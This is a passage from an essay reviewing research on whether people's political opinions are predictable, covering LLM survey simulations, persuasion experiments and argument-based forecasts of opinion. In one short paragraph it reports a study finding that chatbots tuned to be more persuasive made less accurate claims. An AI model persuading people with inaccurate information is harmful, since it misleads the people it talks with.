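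*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that people with weak party ties repeated their survey answers as consistently as strong partisans did. This is also evidence against the idea that uninterested people merely guess.

Noise is only part of the explanation. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2020) reports that ordinary voters' opinions on different policy areas are still only weakly correlated. It cites an estimate by Freeder and colleagues that 20% to 40% of Americans hold opinions that go together in Converse's sense. Most people therefore have lasting opinions that don't follow a party program.

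Language models can predict some of these opinions from others. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell had 376 Americans rate their agreement with 64 statements on a five-point scale. GPT-4o then predicted each answer from eight of the same person's other answers. It was exactly right 45% of the time when those eight were about similar statements and 42% when they were about dissimilar ones, compared with 29% by chance. Even a statistical method trained on other participants' answers was right less than half the time. Predicting the exact answer on a five-point scale is a strict test, but these results give little reason to think that people just repeat a fixed set of opinions.

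The model predicted well which opinions tend to go together. Its estimates of the correlations between statements had a correlation of 0.80 with the real ones, and 0.77 for dissimilar statements. But it greatly exaggerated their strength. The real correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while the model's estimates clustered near −1 and 1.

Part of this exaggeration probably comes from asking for a single best guess, which can also widen the gaps between simulated groups. Suppose half the public wants stricter gun laws, and 55% of that half also wants a carbon tax, compared with 45% of the other half. The best guess is then that each person who wants stricter gun laws also wants the tax, and that each person who doesn't want them doesn't want the tax either. The two opinions are perfectly correlated in these guesses, although their real correlation is only 0.10.

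In *Extrapolating to Unknown Opinions Using LLMs*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied the same ability for groups. They gave an old model, Llama-2 7B, one opinion, such as support for gun control, and compared its answers on 20 other topics with those of people who held that opinion. In nine of ten cases, giving the model the opinion brought its answers closer to those people's answers. Fine-tuning it to argue for the opinion brought its answers closer still, so it had evidently learned some of the connections between opinions from ordinary text.

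### Simulated people follow the party line too closely

Bang and colleagues used three models to simulate the respondents to American surveys from their demographic facts, party and ideology. The simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, distorted the answers most, but it also answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform.

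Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, also compared answers from 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey. They found that answers to different questions were much more closely related in the simulated data than in the real data. Suchecki and Florès estimated how many independent patterns it takes to describe Europeans' answers to 15 questions. The number would be 1 if all the answers followed a single left–right scale and 15 if no two answers were related. It was 9.7 for real people, 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

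Simulations can greatly exaggerate political divides on questions that have little to do with party politics. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that Americans' political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% in simulated answers. If this were a yes-or-no question that divided the public evenly, knowing whether someone was liberal or conservative would let you guess a real person's answer 56% of the time and a simulated person's up to 91% of the time. Larger models were no better than small ones.

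Adding randomness doesn't solve the problem. Bang and colleagues tried raising the randomness setting, inventing life stories for the simulated people, and telling the model to avoid stereotypes. These changes weakened the correlations mostly by making each simulated person inconsistent. With Qwen3.8, the simulated people's answers were only 33% to 59% as stable as those of real people asked again ten days later.

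Giving each simulated person lasting disagreements with their party worked better, for example by making a Republican somewhat more liberal on climate than most other Republicans. In one survey, this reduced the excess correlation between unrelated issues to about 10%, while the answers stayed nearly as stable as real people's. This result fits Ahn and colleagues' finding that most of what distinguishes one person's answers is both lasting and specific to particular questions.

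Some simulations put the parties too far apart, but Verasight's synthetic poll, which used probabilities instead of single guesses, put them too close together. Still, when a model predicts Maria's opinion with certainty from her party, its prediction is poor evidence that she is just repeating her party's positions.

### What arguments and party leaders change

Correlations between opinions don't show how people react when researchers change the arguments they hear or the party that supports a policy.

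In a 2003 experiment, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students about either a generous or a strict welfare policy. When he described only the policy, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the strict one. When he also told them their party's position, they adopted it whatever the policy contained. This looks like strong evidence that party loyalty replaces reasoning.

People can follow their party and still respond to arguments. In 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested 48 messages about 24 policy issues on 4,531 Americans. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. The leader's position often changed people's views more than the message did, but the researchers found no evidence that it meaningfully reduced the message's effect. People seemed to treat the message and the leader's position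 as separate pieces of information.

In the 2022 book *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock reached the related conclusion that when Democrats and Republicans receive the same information, both tend to change their views slightly in the same direction. In an earlier experiment by Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby, newspaper opinion pieces changed the views of both parties' supporters by similar amounts, and part of the change remained a month later.

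Such shifts can leave people as predictable as before. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support the bus tax, and the parties are equally large. A good argument for the tax raises those figures to 74% and 34%. Guessing from party alone is right 70% of the time both before and after. But total support has risen from 50% to 54%, so the tax now passes.

The changes in opinion are usually narrow. Coppock and Green tested whether changing someone's mind on one issue also changes their opinions on related ones, and found little or no such effect. They also describe an experiment by Hopkins and Mummolo in which senators' arguments against wasteful spending mostly changed opinions only on the kind of spending they mentioned. But in a study by Broockman and Kalla, doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed views on gay rights.

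Even politically active people, whose opinions fit together well, mostly changed them one at a time. Coppock and Green suggest that these people may hold consistent opinions partly because others criticize them for being inconsistent. The narrow changes are hard to reconcile with the idea that people only recite a package of opinions, since an argument can apparently change one opinion without changing the rest. They could also mean that people fail to think through the consequences of what they have learned, though often there may be none for their other opinions, because evidence that a bus line wastes money has little bearing on veterans' hospitals.

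Some evidence also suggests that people judge arguments unfairly. In 2006, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found that people rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent more effort refuting those for the other side. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that people rated headlines favoring their own side as about half a point more accurate than those favoring the other side. However, they rated neutral headlines the most accurate, which party loyalty alone wouldn't explain.

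These findings are compatible with Coppock's. Someone may call an argument weak and still become slightly less certain of their own view, and it can be reasonable to doubt a headline that conflicts with one's prior beliefs. But in the experiments, researchers choose what people read, while in ordinary life many people see only one side.

### Conversations with AI

Conspiracy beliefs should be a hard case for the view that people respond to evidence. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The model answered each person's own evidence with counterevidence, and belief fell by 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was just as large two months later. Such beliefs may therefore have persisted partly because few people had the knowledge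 and patience to answer them in detail.

Political views move less. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris before the 2024 election moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That is a small change for any one voter, but large compared with the usual effect of campaign advertising.

People can also change their minds for bad reasons. In a 2025 study with nearly 77,000 participants, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information. But the training methods and prompts that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The participants responded to what looked like evidence, which is reasonable only if one has some way of telling whether it is true.

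Tone may matter as well. Dönmez and Falenska had three older models answer posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Crowdworkers compared these answers with human replies that had changed the poster's mind, and in 83% of cases they thought the model's answer was more likely to change it. Nearly all the models' answers contained expressions of trust, such as "I understand your perspective", which were rare in the successful human replies. But the crowdworkers were guessing how someone else would react, so their judgments don't show that the models would have changed more minds.

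Simulated people are a poor substitute for real participants in these experiments. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), people and simulated people discussed environmental behavior with a chatbot. Simulations based on real participants changed by 7.5 points more than the participants did, and invented people changed by 11.1 points more. A simulated public can be more partisan than the real one before a debate and too easy to persuade during it.

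### Forecasting opinion from the arguments

If people respond to arguments, we should be able to predict some changes in public opinion from the arguments themselves. Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and their colleagues have tried this for moral issues such as abortion, free speech and the death penalty. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) explains the theory. In line with Haidt's findings, both liberals and conservatives accept arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives. An opinion that people can defend with arguments that both sides accept should therefore gain more supporters than it loses.

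To measure this advantage, the researchers show people a question, such as whether the law should forbid prayer in public schools, and ask which kinds of argument support each answer. If $k_{\text{yes}}$ of the four widely accepted kinds support "yes" and $k_{\text{no}}$ support "no", the advantage of "yes" is

$$A = \frac{k_{\text{yes}} - k_{\text{no}}}{4}$$

Someone who thinks that fairness and harm support "yes" and liberty supports "no" gives "yes" an advantage of 0.25. The researchers average this advantage over all participants. Liberals and conservatives largely agree about which arguments support which side, even though they disagree about the answer. Across 27 issues, the advantages calculated separately for the two groups correlated at 0.92.

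A small advantage can produce a steady trend. Suppose that in each decade 10% of an opinion's opponents adopt it and 5% of its supporters abandon it. If $x$ is the share who hold the opinion, the share a decade later is

$$x' = 0.95x + 0.10(1 - x)$$

Support rises from 40% to 44%, then to 47%, and eventually levels off at 67%. One could forecast this trend without knowing which individuals will change their minds.

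According to Eriksson and colleagues, opinions tend to gain support at a speed proportional to their advantage. They have also used their measure of this advantage to forecast changes between polls taken several years apart. In surveys of about 22,000 Americans, liberals who often discussed politics were more likely to hold the liberal view on moral issues than liberals who rarely did, especially where that view had a large advantage. Among conservatives, discussion made little difference, as the theory predicts.

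The surveys can't show that discussion caused the liberals' opinions, because people who talk a lot about politics differ from others in many ways. The measure could also partly reflect past trends, if people learn the best arguments for an opinion once it has become popular. Successful forecasts of later polls are harder to explain this way. An argument that most people accept may still be wrong. The theory also covers only moral questions, so it can't be used to predict opinions on, for example, a tax on buses.

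If the theory is right, public opinion is predictable for the same reason as a good chess player's moves, because people respond to reasons.

### Who changes their mind in a written debate

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models could predict the opinions of people who had read debates on a former debating website. These readers voted on who had argued better and gave their own position before and after reading. For 751 votes on abortion, same-sex marriage and the death penalty, models had to predict whether the reader was for, against or undecided. GPT-4 correctly predicted about 43% of positions before the debate and 44% after it. Crowdworkers were correct about 40% of the time, and random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

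A statistical model trained on other readers predicted 58% of the positions before the debate. But it also used readers' stated positions on a list of issues that included abortion and the death penalty, so in some cases it may have had something close to the answer. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may do better, but the older models were far from fully predicting readers' positions from a short profile.

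ChangeMyView shows more directly what changes people's minds, because users mark replies that changed theirs. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) analyzed 100,170 posts and 5.8 million replies. About 1% of the replies had such a mark, which is more than one for every two posts, though some posts received several marks and many received none.

In one example, a user wrote that the law should treat massive companies and local businesses differently. The user marked three replies as convincing. The first was that a large business would be hard to define, the second that the law already treats the two differently, and the third that the change would probably hurt the people it was supposed to help. All three replies contained reasons directly relevant to the proposal.

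Na and DeDeo also sorted the replies by the words they used. Those that discussed causes and examples, or personal experience, did relatively well. Those that mainly questioned whether the other person's point was relevant did badly, whatever the subject. Users who succeeded repeatedly tended to argue concretely and impersonally. The forum is far from typical, since its members have asked others to change their minds and moderators enforce strict rules. The results show that people can respond to reasons in a public argument, but not how often they do so elsewhere.

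### If a model can write both sides

Public debates may repeat themselves because there are a limited number of arguments to make. Støstad, Lobeck and de Meulenaer (2026), in *Universes of Arguments*, used a language model to find arguments for economic redistribution in speeches from the US Congress and the Norwegian parliament between 2015 and 2022. They then looked for two broad kinds of argument, those that appeal to fairness and those that appeal to the effects of inequality on society, such as crime or distrust.

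| Share of excerpts favoring redistribution | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| With a fairness argument | 52% | 66% |
| With an argument about effects on society | 13% | 37% |

Some excerpts contain both kinds of argument, and many only state a position or discuss procedure. The researchers didn't count the different arguments within each kind, so the table doesn't show how many there are in total. For example, the claims that inequality causes crime and that it weakens democracy are in the same row but need different evidence.

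The comparison shows that politicians don't simply use whatever arguments would convince people. In a survey experiment, Americans found the two kinds of argument about equally convincing on average, but members of Congress used fairness arguments about four times as often as the other kind. A debate can be repetitive because its participants leave out good arguments, even if the audience would listen to them.

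The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *ChaitGPT*, argues that competition for attention leads well-known commentators to gain readers by either pleasing or outraging a political camp, until it is hard to tell their columns from a language model's imitation. A reader objected that the opinions of someone like Martin Luther King would also be predictable, because King held firmly to good principles. Farrell agreed that this was fair and said he was judging how surprising writers are, not how virtuous. Another reader doubted that a model could have produced King's positions on justice and violence, which were more complicated than they look.

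Commentators and politicians supply most of the words in a public debate, and as Converse argued, their opinions on different issues are much more tightly connected than those of their audience. A model might therefore write a convincing television debate about the bus tax but wrongly predict what viewers like Maria think of it.

A model that can write both sides of a debate has learned which arguments people usually make. Those arguments can still be good, just as a lawyer's case is no weaker because the opposing lawyer could have written it. The two sides may also differ in strength, since a model can write a defence of a claim that is plainly false. In a debate about a local tax to fund buses, a few considerations may cover nearly everything that matters, such as the cost, the number of passengers and who pays. A model can list them all without having the passenger figures.

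A county could use such a model to test how scripted its own debate is. Before publishing its report on bus use, the county could have the model write the speeches each side would give if the report found full buses and if it found empty ones. If the report then found full buses and opponents of the tax still gave the speech written for empty ones, they would probably be ignoring the report.
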